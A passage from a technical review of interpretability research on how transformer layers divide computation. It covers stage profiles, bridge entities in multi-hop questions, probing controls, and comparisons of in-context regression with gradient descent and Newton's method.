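A repeated profile also may not last when a model runs for more loops than it did in training. Ouro's stages drifted, while those of the converted Llama remained stable. To isolate the cause, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae that differed in the factor controlling how much of the hidden state carries over from one loop to the next. The stages stayed the same for up to 128 loops when this factor was 0.25, although training had used at most 16, but they drifted and the predictions got worse when it was 1.

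Ordinary models can lose a stage too. According to *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026), a standard transformer mixes, compresses and refines, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe. Adding gates that filter what attention passes on improves performance and may reduce or remove the need for a separate compression stage. If so, compression is one way for a transformer to handle irrelevant context, but predicting text doesn't require it.

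### How stages emerge in training

The training data matter as well as the network's design. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained small GPT-2-style networks to complete sentences from an artificial grammar. Each symbol in the grammar expands into two or three others, and three rounds of expansion produce a sentence. Because the expansions vary, a network cannot directly identify which words belong together.

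Early in training, the networks predicted the last word from the one or two words before it, and only the first few layers contributed. Later in training, probes could read increasingly abstract parts of the sentence's structure. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, probes could first read the most abstract part around the middle, and the second half gradually improved the prediction. Parley calls this an encoder-decoder structure because the first half encodes the sentence and the second half decodes it into a word. It resembles the inside-outside algorithm, the standard method for this problem, which works up from the words to the structure and then back down to the missing word.

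Parley also trained networks on sentences in which every symbol expands into exactly three others, so the words are always grouped the same way. A three-layer network learned this task, and its prediction improved by one level of the grammar per layer, without the turn in the middle. The two kinds of network reached almost the same error on the same test sentences but divided the computation differently across their layers. This difference seems to reflect whether training had required them to resolve ambiguity. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the networks differ in depth, but Parley could not get a three-layer network to master the varied sentences.

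### What a shared profile supports

The two people who sum the numbers from 1 to 100 in different ways both read the question, calculate, and write down the answer. They share all three stages but not the algorithm, because they calculate differently. "Feature engineering" is about as broad a description as "calculate". A shared profile doesn't even show that two models compute the same function, since models with the same stages often predict different tokens.

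GPT-2 and Pythia both show Lad and colleagues' four stages, but Sun and Toneva note that the two models use different circuits for the indirect object task. Different circuits can implement the same algorithm, but in this case common stages did not guarantee a common mechanism.

The profiles may also look alike for a simpler reason. Every transformer in these studies starts with separate tokens and has to end with scores for the next one. Information from other positions can only arrive through attention, so some mixing has to come before any prediction that uses context. The last layers must put the result into a form that the unembedding can read. These constraints apply whatever happens in between. The looped models and Parley's networks support this explanation, because their profiles changed with the design or the training data.

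Models with similar designs, trained on similar text, may well learn similar algorithms, so a common cause doesn't show that their algorithms differ. But the profile would probably look much the same whether the algorithms were similar or different, so it is weak evidence for either possibility.

A shared profile does support the claim that models divide their work similarly by depth, which can help in choosing layers. For example, someone classifying texts using a new model's hidden states should try its middle layers first, and someone shortening a model should keep the first layer. The exact positions of stages are less likely to carry over between models. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that three models solve arithmetic word problems in the same order: they strip away the story, plan the operations, attach the numbers, and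 calculate. The first stage ends 26–28% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B, but 48% of the way through Qwen-2.5-14B.

These stages are more specific than "feature engineering", but their order may follow from the problem itself, since a model can hardly calculate before it has the numbers and the operation. An intermediate variable would be better evidence if one algorithm needed it and the alternatives didn't, as with the running total in the summing example. If two networks both held such a value, and changing it altered both answers as it would in that algorithm, they would have more in common than the way they split the work into stages.

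Researchers could also test how often stage profiles miss a real difference in computation. They could train networks of the same design to solve one task by two known algorithms, then take the usual measurements at each layer. If the profiles matched, researchers could not use them to distinguish those algorithms. If the profiles reliably differed, a match between two unfamiliar networks would be stronger evidence of a shared computation.

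## Intermediate answers found inside a model

Questions that chain two facts give researchers a specific intermediate answer to look for. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a person would first recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that he was married to Yoko Ono. Each step is called a hop, and the unstated intermediate answer, Lennon, is called the bridge entity. If x is the song, f maps a song to its performer, and g maps a person to their spouse, then the bridge entity is f(x) and the final answer is g(f(x)).

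A model could also get the answer without identifying Lennon, if it saw "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together so often in training that it links them directly. The two methods give the same output, but only the first has the bridge entity, Lennon, as an intermediate variable. Finding Lennon in the hidden states before the answer appears is therefore some evidence for the first method. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the model uses this representation of Lennon to produce the answer.

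### One hop after another

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested each hop separately, with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they checked whether "the singer of 'Superstition'" makes a model recall Stevie Wonder internally more than a description of someone else does. For the second, they checked whether strengthening that recall makes the model use its stored information about him more. For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed both hops. On average, however, the evidence was substantial only for the first hop, which was also the only one to become clearer in larger models.

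Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked where in the network each hop happens. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and removed those that a model could answer from an incomplete prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They used Patchscopes, which puts a hidden state into words by copying it into a second prompt. They applied it at the last token of the song title and at the last token of the whole prompt. For questions that the 32-layer model Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they recovered the bridge entity at the title in 46% of cases, on average first at layer 8.9. They recovered the final answer at the end of the prompt in 74% of cases, on average first at layer 13.5. In all six models they tested, the bridge entity appeared at an earlier layer than the final answer, on average.

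They concluded that early layers find the bridge entity, middle layers carry it to the end of the prompt, and later layers use it to find the answer. The bridge entity did appear at the end of the prompt, but in three of the six models it first appeared there slightly later, on average, than the answer that supposedly depends on it, which fits less well with this account.

If the hops happen in order, a model might fail because it identifies the bridge entity only after the layers that store the second fact. To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong although it could recall each fact separately, and copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one so that more layers could process it. This "back-patching" corrected 32–66% of the errors, depending on the model and the token. But they counted an error as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and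 a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such pairs. The result shows that extra processing can often produce the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how the model normally reaches it.

Replacing the bridge entity is a more direct test. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Single units in a network often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which, and found that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". Alongside these two steps, the model seemed to use a shortcut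 to the answer.

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly. The researchers describe their examples as selected successes and say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The experiment therefore shows that a model can answer in two steps, but not how often it does.

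Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 50 two-hop prompts. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a hidden state affects the model's tendency to produce each token now or later, averaged over many contexts. This gives a direction for each token, which researchers can use to read a concept or replace it. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" in the hidden state changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across the 50 prompts, such swaps made the answer for the new concept the top prediction 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

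The "spider" direction might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without the model looking up the number of legs. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared it with swapping the answers directly. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model still has to look up the number of legs. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that the approach also works when the first fact comes from an image. A vision-language model shown a Canadian flag changed its answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica" after an intervention on the country. In 40 such questions, changing both the country and the capital gave more control over the answer than changing the country alone, so the answer did not always change to match the new country.

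### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model works hop by hop, the bridge entity should appear before anything that depends on it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on longer chains using MQuAKE, a set of two- to four-hop questions that includes every intermediate fact. They studied GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, and kept only the questions where the model got both the full question and each individual hop right. This left 408 questions for GPT-J, only 42 of them with four hops, and 1,214 for Llama 3.

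They used the same Patchscopes procedure as Biran and colleagues. The second prompt lists a few entities with descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends with an "x". They replace the hidden state of the "x" with the one under study. If the model continues by naming the bridge entity, they count that entity as decodable at the layer the hidden state came from. The table gives the average earliest layer at which the first bridge entity can be decoded from the last token of the question's subject, and the average earliest layer at which the final answer can be decoded from the last token of the question.

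| Model | Hops | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer appears on average before the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. None of the other averages in the table shows it, including the four-hop average for GPT-J. The pattern is a little more common if we also count later bridge entities. On three-hop questions in Llama 3, the second bridge entity first appears at the subject at layer 7.41 on average, well after the final answer.

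Averages also hide differences between questions. Two-hop questions show the expected order on average, but individual ones often don't follow it. Liu and colleagues examined the questions for which they could decode both entities in Llama 3, fewer than half of the total. Among these, the final answer came first in 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop and 69.8% of four-hop.

To explain this, Liu and colleagues propose that models "recall and extract". Early MLP layers bring up many facts related to the words so far, possibly including the final answer, and attention in later layers picks out what the question needs. The probability of the right answer is then a sum over different paths. For a two-hop question with subject e0, bridge entity e1 and answer e2, it is roughly

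P(e2) ≈ P(hops) × P(e1 | e0) × P(e2 | e1) + P(direct) × P(e2 | direct) + other paths

Here P(hops) and P(direct) are the weights of the two main paths, and the relations in the question are left out for simplicity. On this account, earlier studies saw the hop-by-hop path because it is the most likely for short questions. The Dallas experiment is also consistent with a model that relies on both paths, since Lindsey and colleagues found two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut.

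Liu and colleagues also tested whether early recall at the end of the question affects the answer. They added noise to the subject's embedding, recorded the resulting hidden states, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. Disturbing early layers at the last tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the subject did in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3. This fits poorly with their explanation, because the four-hop inversion appears in Llama 3 and not in GPT-J. The early answer in Llama 3 may be readable without contributing much to the output.

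### What the earliest layer measures

The order in which entities become decodable may differ from the order in which the model computes them. The second run in Patchscopes can add information, so a hidden state that contains only "Imagine" and the idea of a performer might still yield "John Lennon". Biran and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the original run could presumably extract the same information. But the earliest layer where an entity can be decoded then shows only when the model could work it out from the hidden state, which may be well before it does.

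*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, in tests on Llama 3 and Ministral models, Patchscopes did no better than a baseline with no access to the hidden states. This is less of a concern in the multi-hop studies because the second prompt does not mention the question, so anything in the output specific to the question has to come from the hidden state or from chance.

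Chance strongly affects the earliest layer at which an entity appears. Biran and colleagues copied each hidden state into every layer of the second run and sampled three continuations per layer, so each hidden state in a 32-layer model gave an entity about 96 chances to appear. Suppose Patchscopes always recovers two entities from layer 10 onwards, but at each earlier layer it names one by accident 5% of the time and the other 15% of the time. Counting layers from 0, the average earliest layers for the two entities would be about 7.6 and 4.6, even though the model computed both at the same depth.

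Liu and colleagues acknowledge that early layers can produce common entities, such as countries and cities, at random. They therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. This changed some averages a lot. In GPT-J, for example, the average layer at which the final answer to three-hop questions first appeared at the subject rose from 2.55 to 6.28. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17. A second version of the filter, applied to each question separately, left a gap of 0.78 layers.

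The result also depends on how strongly a value must appear before it counts as present. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has the intermediate values 21 and 42 and the answer 49. In the Jacobian lens, all three numbers began to rise in rank together. They separated only about 71% of the way through the network, where 21 reached the top rank, followed by 42 about 8% later and 49 in the final layers. Interventions confirmed that the values affect the computation at these depths. Measuring when each number first appears would suggest that the model computes all three at once, while measuring when each reaches the top rank gives the right order.

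Layer-order inversion is therefore good evidence against a strict rule that each entity becomes readable only after the one before it, but weaker evidence that the model computes the answer without the bridge entity. A more direct test of whether the model uses the bridge entity would be to replace it at successive layers and record when this stops changing the answer.

### One kind of task, two mechanisms

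A single model may also use different methods for questions of the same form. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 3B tasks of the form g(f(x)) and used the logit lens to look for f(x) in cases where the model got both steps and the full question right. The English antonym appeared clearly in the middle of the network when the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, but the director did not appear when it had to give the birth year of a film's director.

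Each example's score was the reciprocal of the intermediate answer's best rank in any layer, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and close to 0 for a very low rank. In 82% of the examples the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the model usually seemed either to answer directly or to go through the intermediate answer. Which method it used had little to do with accuracy and was more closely related to how the model stores words. It tended to answer directly on tasks where one fixed shift in the embedding space leads from the inputs to the answers.

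Finding a bridge entity in one task therefore does not show that the same model uses one in another task of the same form. A missing signal does not prove that a model skips a step, but Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with Patchscopes and with interventions.

### From readable to used

A bridge entity can be readable without playing any part in the answer. With trained probes there is an earlier doubt, because a probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the result in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this by training the same probe on a task with random labels. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task might randomly label "dog" a verb and "run" an adjective, and keep these labels throughout. The network has no reason to represent them, so a probe that predicts them well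 must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that such a low score leaves it unclear whether the probe found the property in the hidden states.

The measure can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states contain nothing that helps with a random task. For instance, hidden states that identify each word make it easy to memorise a label for that word. Researchers can also design controls for a particular alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden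 States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. States from earlier in the chain help more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising a state's position. The controls therefore used labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 probes still did better than their controls.

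Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that a model's hidden states contain the information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from the hidden states of the language model BERT and measured how its predictions changed. They trained a linear probe to detect the property, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this until a new linear probe could no longer detect it. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. How well a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on it.

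Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, with four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming an author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language. The name of the language appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often in all four. But when they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, only its answers to the first two tasks changed. It still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. The similar readouts therefore did not show that the four tasks use this variable in the same way.

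The model needs information about a passage's language to continue it, so it presumably stores that information somewhere else as well. Their test of two-hop questions suggests that a small part of a representation can have more effect on the answer than the rest. They built a probe for each bridge entity and split it into a part that the Jacobian lens can express, which accounts for about 10–15% of the probe's variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part redirected the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder redirected it in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the small part fixed.

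A model can also form the right bridge entity and then fail to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only 95% of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact was among that 95%. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, although the lower layers still produced the bridge entity.

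Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the network recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge entity and have to look up a second fact. Making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four raised accuracy to 97% on questions where only the second fact had not appeared in two-hop questions during training, and to 84% where neither fact had. Finding a readable bridge entity would not have distinguished the questions the original network could answer from those it could not.

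*Filler tokens* are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. Some models answer better with them, so they are a useful test of whether hidden intermediate results matter. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Using the logit lens, they found the first number early in the row of dots, the second number later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so the model had found the facts but failed to add them.

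To test whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues took two questions that differed in one fact and copied what attention reads from the dots in one question into the other. In a simpler task with a single fact and 100 dots, the answer that matched the copied fact rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. In the two-fact task, copying just the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole row, while copying the other 41 had little effect. The values at the dots influence the answer, but the 13% rate suggests that the model also gets information from elsewhere, such as the question itself.

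An intermediate value can also stop influencing the answer before the model gives it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a model that reasons in a series of hidden states instead of words. Replacing the hidden state at the start of the series with one that had a different intermediate value changed the answer to match the new value in 90.1% of cases. The same replacement at the fifth step did so in 0.5%.

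These swaps show that an intermediate value affects the model's output, which is stronger evidence than being able to read the value from the model. They don't show whether the model needs the value. In the Dallas example, replacing Texas with California changed the answer, but if the Texas features had been missing, the shortcut might still have produced "Austin". Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models can still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers remove their knowledge of the first hop.

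If a model keeps a second copy of the bridge entity, or has backup components like those in GPT-2's indirect object circuit, removing one copy may do no harm even though the model normally uses that copy. But removing too much can damage unrelated computation and make the entity look more important than it is. To show that a model needs the bridge entity, researchers would have to remove it everywhere and confirm that the model can still answer questions that don't depend on it, such as single-hop questions.

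## Layers compared with the steps of a known procedure

Some algorithms start with a rough answer and improve it at every step. If a network works this way, each layer should give a better answer than the one before, and researchers can compare these answers with the steps of a known algorithm. They have done this most thoroughly for transformers that learn a simple numerical rule from examples in the prompt. Some researchers concluded that these transformers perform gradient descent, and others that they do something closer to Newton's method.

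### Gradient descent in an attention layer

The task is linear regression. Each prompt contains example pairs of an input x and an output y, followed by one more input whose output the network has to predict. Each x is a short list of numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them. The coefficients stay the same within a prompt but change between prompts, so the network has to infer them from the examples.

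Gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero, calculates how the squared error on the examples would change if each coefficient changed slightly, and moves the coefficients a small step in the direction that lowers the error. As von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, show, a single attention layer can take one such step. It has to use linear attention, which leaves out the operation that normally turns attention scores into proportions. For N examples and a step size of η (eta), the prediction for a new input x after the first step is

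prediction = (η/N) × sum over all examples of y_i (x_i · x)

Here x_i · x multiplies the two inputs number by number and adds up the results. An attention head compares two tokens in the same way, so a head that compares inputs and copies outputs can calculate the whole formula. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the right coefficient is 2. If η is 0.2 and x is 3, the formula gives 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. This is half the right answer, 6, because one step moves the coefficient only from 0 to 1.

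The formula shows only that suitable weights exist. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) also proves that a transformer can take a gradient step, but von Oswald and colleagues point out that training may not find those weights. They therefore trained a single linear attention layer and compared it with their own construction. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best step size. After they corrected for scale, its weights nearly matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of both sets of weights performed just as well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way. The evidence for one layer is strong because it covers the weights and the pattern of failures as well as the predictions.

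Deeper networks matched gradient descent less closely, with two-layer and five-layer networks doing better than two and five steps of it, respectively. Von Oswald and colleagues could match these networks with a variant, GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step. For the five-layer network, they had to tune the step size and the strength of the transformation separately for each layer, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now made the predictions worse. The evidence that a deep network performs GD++ is therefore mainly that its outputs match those of an algorithm the researchers had adjusted to fit them.

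### Matching each layer to a number of steps

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a more ordinary transformer, a GPT-2-style network with 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and standard attention. Each input had 20 numbers, and each prompt had up to 40 examples. They trained a separate readout to get a prediction from each layer and left the rest of the network unchanged.

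They compared these predictions with gradient descent and with an iterative form of Newton's method. If the matrix X holds the inputs of all the examples and y their outputs, one can find the best coefficients by inverting the matrix S = XᵀX and multiplying the result by Xᵀy. Newton's method approaches the inverse through a series of estimates M, each calculated from the last:

M' = 2M − MSM

Fu and colleagues scored the similarity between a layer and an algorithm in two ways:

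- Similarity of errors. The network predicts each output in a prompt from the examples before it, which gives a list of errors. The score is the cosine similarity between this list and the algorithm's errors, averaged over many prompts. It is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.
- Similarity of induced weights. The researchers find the coefficients that best reproduce the layer's predictions on many new inputs, and compare them with the algorithm's coefficients, again by cosine similarity.

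They then looked for the number of algorithm steps that best matched each layer. By similarity of errors, layer 3 best matched 2 iterations of Newton's method, and layers 4 to 9 matched about 5, 8, 10, 14, 17 and 20. The increase is nearly linear, at about three iterations per layer. The last layers add little because both the network and Newton's method have almost reached the exact solution. For gradient descent, the best match was about 50 steps at layer 6, 200 at layer 7 and 900 at layer 9. These numbers are rough, since neighbouring step counts often have almost the same score, but they clearly grow much faster than the number of layers.

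The scores are less informative than this pattern. At layer 9, the best score was 0.993 for Newton's method and 0.986 for gradient descent. At layer 2, the similarity of errors to one Newton iteration was already 0.92, although the similarity of induced weights was about zero. The errors were probably similar because a layer that has learned nothing and an algorithm that has barely started both predict values near zero.

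### Why the step counts diverge

The difference between the two patterns follows from how fast each algorithm reduces its error. Suppose each input is a single number, so that S is also a single number, s, and let η now include the division by N. One step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the coefficient by 1 − ηs. After k steps, the remaining share of the original error is

(1 − ηs)^k

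For Newton's method, the remaining share is 1 − sM, which is zero when M is exactly 1/s. Substituting the formula for M' gives

1 − sM' = 1 − 2sM + s²M² = (1 − sM)²

Each iteration squares the share of the error that remains. In the table, the starting M leaves 0.9 of the error, and gradient descent also leaves 0.9 after its first step.

| Newton iterations | Share of the error left | Gradient steps that leave the same share |
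|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.001 | 64 |

Three Newton iterations are equivalent to eight gradient steps, and six are equivalent to 64. If each layer completes three more Newton iterations, the equivalent number of gradient steps grows eightfold per layer. Any network that matches Newton's method at a constant number of iterations per layer will therefore also match gradient descent, with the number of gradient steps growing exponentially with depth.

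The two algorithms can even produce identical answers. If M starts as η times the identity matrix, k Newton iterations give exactly the same coefficients as 2^k gradient steps, however many numbers each input has. Fu and colleagues start M from a multiple of S, so their two algorithms don't coincide exactly. But the example shows why one layer's prediction isn't enough to identify the algorithm that produced it, and why they needed the spacing between layers.

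The gap widens when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The step size for gradient descent then has to be small enough for the direction with the largest s, which slows progress in the others. If the largest s is 100 times the smallest, gradient descent may remove only 1% of the error per step in the slowest direction. It would need 459 steps to reduce that error to below 1%, while Newton's method would need nine iterations from the same start. In a test with such inputs, Fu and colleagues found that the transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, whereas gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. A 12-layer network that took one or even ten gradient steps per layer could not have done so well.

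They also trained an LSTM, an older design that reads its input in order and keeps a running memory. Its predictions didn't improve from layer to layer, and its errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each example. The comparison therefore doesn't find Newton's method in every network that learns the task.

### A rate of convergence is not an algorithm

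Fu and colleagues also compared the transformer with BFGS, an algorithm that estimates the inverse from how the gradient changes between one set of coefficients and the next. BFGS never calculates MSM, but its steps also matched layers 6 to 11 along a straight line. Newton's method and BFGS matched each other linearly too, once BFGS had taken enough steps. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, one that uses information about how the gradient itself changes, and not that it performs Newton's method specifically.

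Progress of three Newton iterations per layer may not mean that each layer performs three separate operations. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of related methods in which one step raises the remaining error to the power n. Newton's method is the case n = 2. With n = 8, one step has the same effect as three Newton iterations, because squaring a number three times raises it to the eighth power. A layer could follow either procedure and give the same answer. The number of iterations per layer also depends on the network. In a version with one head per layer, layer 9 matched about 13 iterations instead of 20.

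The match therefore meets only part of the second criterion for sameness, equal intermediate values. The predictions at each layer resemble an algorithm's successive answers, but Fu and colleagues did not look in the hidden states for M, which is also an intermediate variable. They can rule out plain gradient descent at a few steps per layer, because its speed does not match the network's, whatever form its variables take.

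Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k iterations of Newton's method exactly, but this doesn't show that the trained network does so. In their construction, three layers prepare the data, each of the next k layers does one iteration, and the last five produce the prediction. A 12-layer network built this way could complete only four iterations. The trained network matched about 20 iterations by layer 9, so it must work differently. The proof also uses a simplified form of attention for the iterations, in which every token can attend to all the others.

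Giannou and colleagues extend the theory to logistic regression, where the network has to predict which of two classes an input belongs to. There is no direct formula for the best coefficients, and Newton's method has to invert a new matrix at every step. They construct a transformer that carries out Newton's method with very few layers. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. But the width grows with 1/ε⁸, so making the error ten times smaller can require 100 million times the width. Their result shows that a transformer can carry out Newton's method, but not that training produces one that does. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a different account of the same task, in which transformers use a form of gradient descent that rescales the gradient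 at each step.

A network may not need to iterate. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer that directly calculates the best answer for a simple regression. Training didn't always reproduce this design. In one run, the network apparently did not perform a division in the layer where the design places it. The paper also describes the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent as still unclear.

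### Reading the update from the weights

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by working out a layer's operations from its weights. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained networks with linear attention and no MLPs to fill in a missing block of a matrix. Regression is the special case in which the missing block is a single number. They removed unnecessary heads and rounded the weights, checking that performance didn't suffer, until they could write a simple rule for what each layer does to the matrix.

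With A for the known inputs, B for their outputs, C for the new inputs and D for the current prediction, the rule includes two kinds of update:

- The layer replaces A with A − a AAᵀA, where a is a small number that depends on the size of A. This reduces the differences between directions in which the data vary a lot and those in which they vary little.
- It replaces D with D − b BAᵀC, where b is another such number. This improves the prediction using the adjusted data.

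It also adjusts B and C to keep them consistent with A. Suppose the data have a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and a is one third. The first update changes the spreads to about 0.67 and 0.10, so their ratio falls from 10 to 6.7. As the layers repeat this, the problem becomes easier to solve, and later updates to the prediction make faster progress.

The extracted rule reproduced the networks' hidden states after each layer with a mean squared difference of less than 0.0006. Lutz and colleagues also separately trained networks in which each head could see only part of the data, and others in which each head had to compress the data first. Both kinds used the same basic rule, with an added averaging step or random projection. This is better evidence of a shared algorithm than similar predictions would be, because it shows which operations the networks have in common and where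 they differ.

But researchers still disagree about what to call the update rule. When a single number is missing, the rule is GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues saw as an improved gradient descent. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that GD++ can converge at the rate typical of second-order methods such as Newton's. Lutz and colleagues consider it closer to Newton's method. They object to calling it gradient descent because gradient descent adjusts a set of coefficients, and the network is never told to find them. Everyone agrees on the update. As in the dispute over the versions of Euclid's algorithm, the question is which differences matter.

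These results come from small networks with linear attention, and nobody has shown that Fu and colleagues' GPT-2-style transformer uses the same rule. If researchers could locate the current coefficients in its hidden state, adding an error to them could help show which rule it uses. Gradient descent starts each step from its current coefficients, so the error would shrink gradually, for example to 0.9 and then 0.81 of its original size. Newton's method calculates new coefficients from M each time, so the error would disappear at the next iteration. Changing M would affect all later Newton estimates, while gradient descent has no such variable. None of the regression studies described here replaces a supposed iterate in this way. Von Oswald and colleagues come closest when they change the scale of the inputs and apply a trained layer repeatedly, but neither test alters the intermediate values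 the network computes.

### Layer order and human processing

Neuroscientists make a similar comparison with a process whose steps they don't know in advance. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) argue that the order of a language model's layers corresponds to the order in which the brain processes language over time. They published an *Author Correction* in April 2026.

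Comparisons between models and brains often use encoding models, which predict brain activity from a language model's hidden states. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, epilepsy patients with electrodes on the brain listened to a 30-minute story. For each electrode and each layer, the researchers fitted an encoding model to predict the response to every word. The layer that predicted best differed between brain regions, in a pattern consistent with an organised hierarchy of language processing. Researchers can also compare timing by repeating the fit at different delays after each word and checking whether deeper layers predict best at longer delays.

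In the same study, the layer that best matched the brain response came relatively earlier in larger models, so one brain response can match different relative depths in different models. Some of the models were trained on the same data, which made it possible to separate the effect of size from that of the data.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) presents a more basic objection to reading these matches as evidence of a shared procedure. It argues that good predictions show that the hidden states contain information about brain activity, but not why they do. The brain and the model may perform similar computations, or both may reflect patterns in the language itself. It also raises the questions of what "hierarchy" refers to and whether the layers that predict best form a coherent pattern across the whole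 brain.

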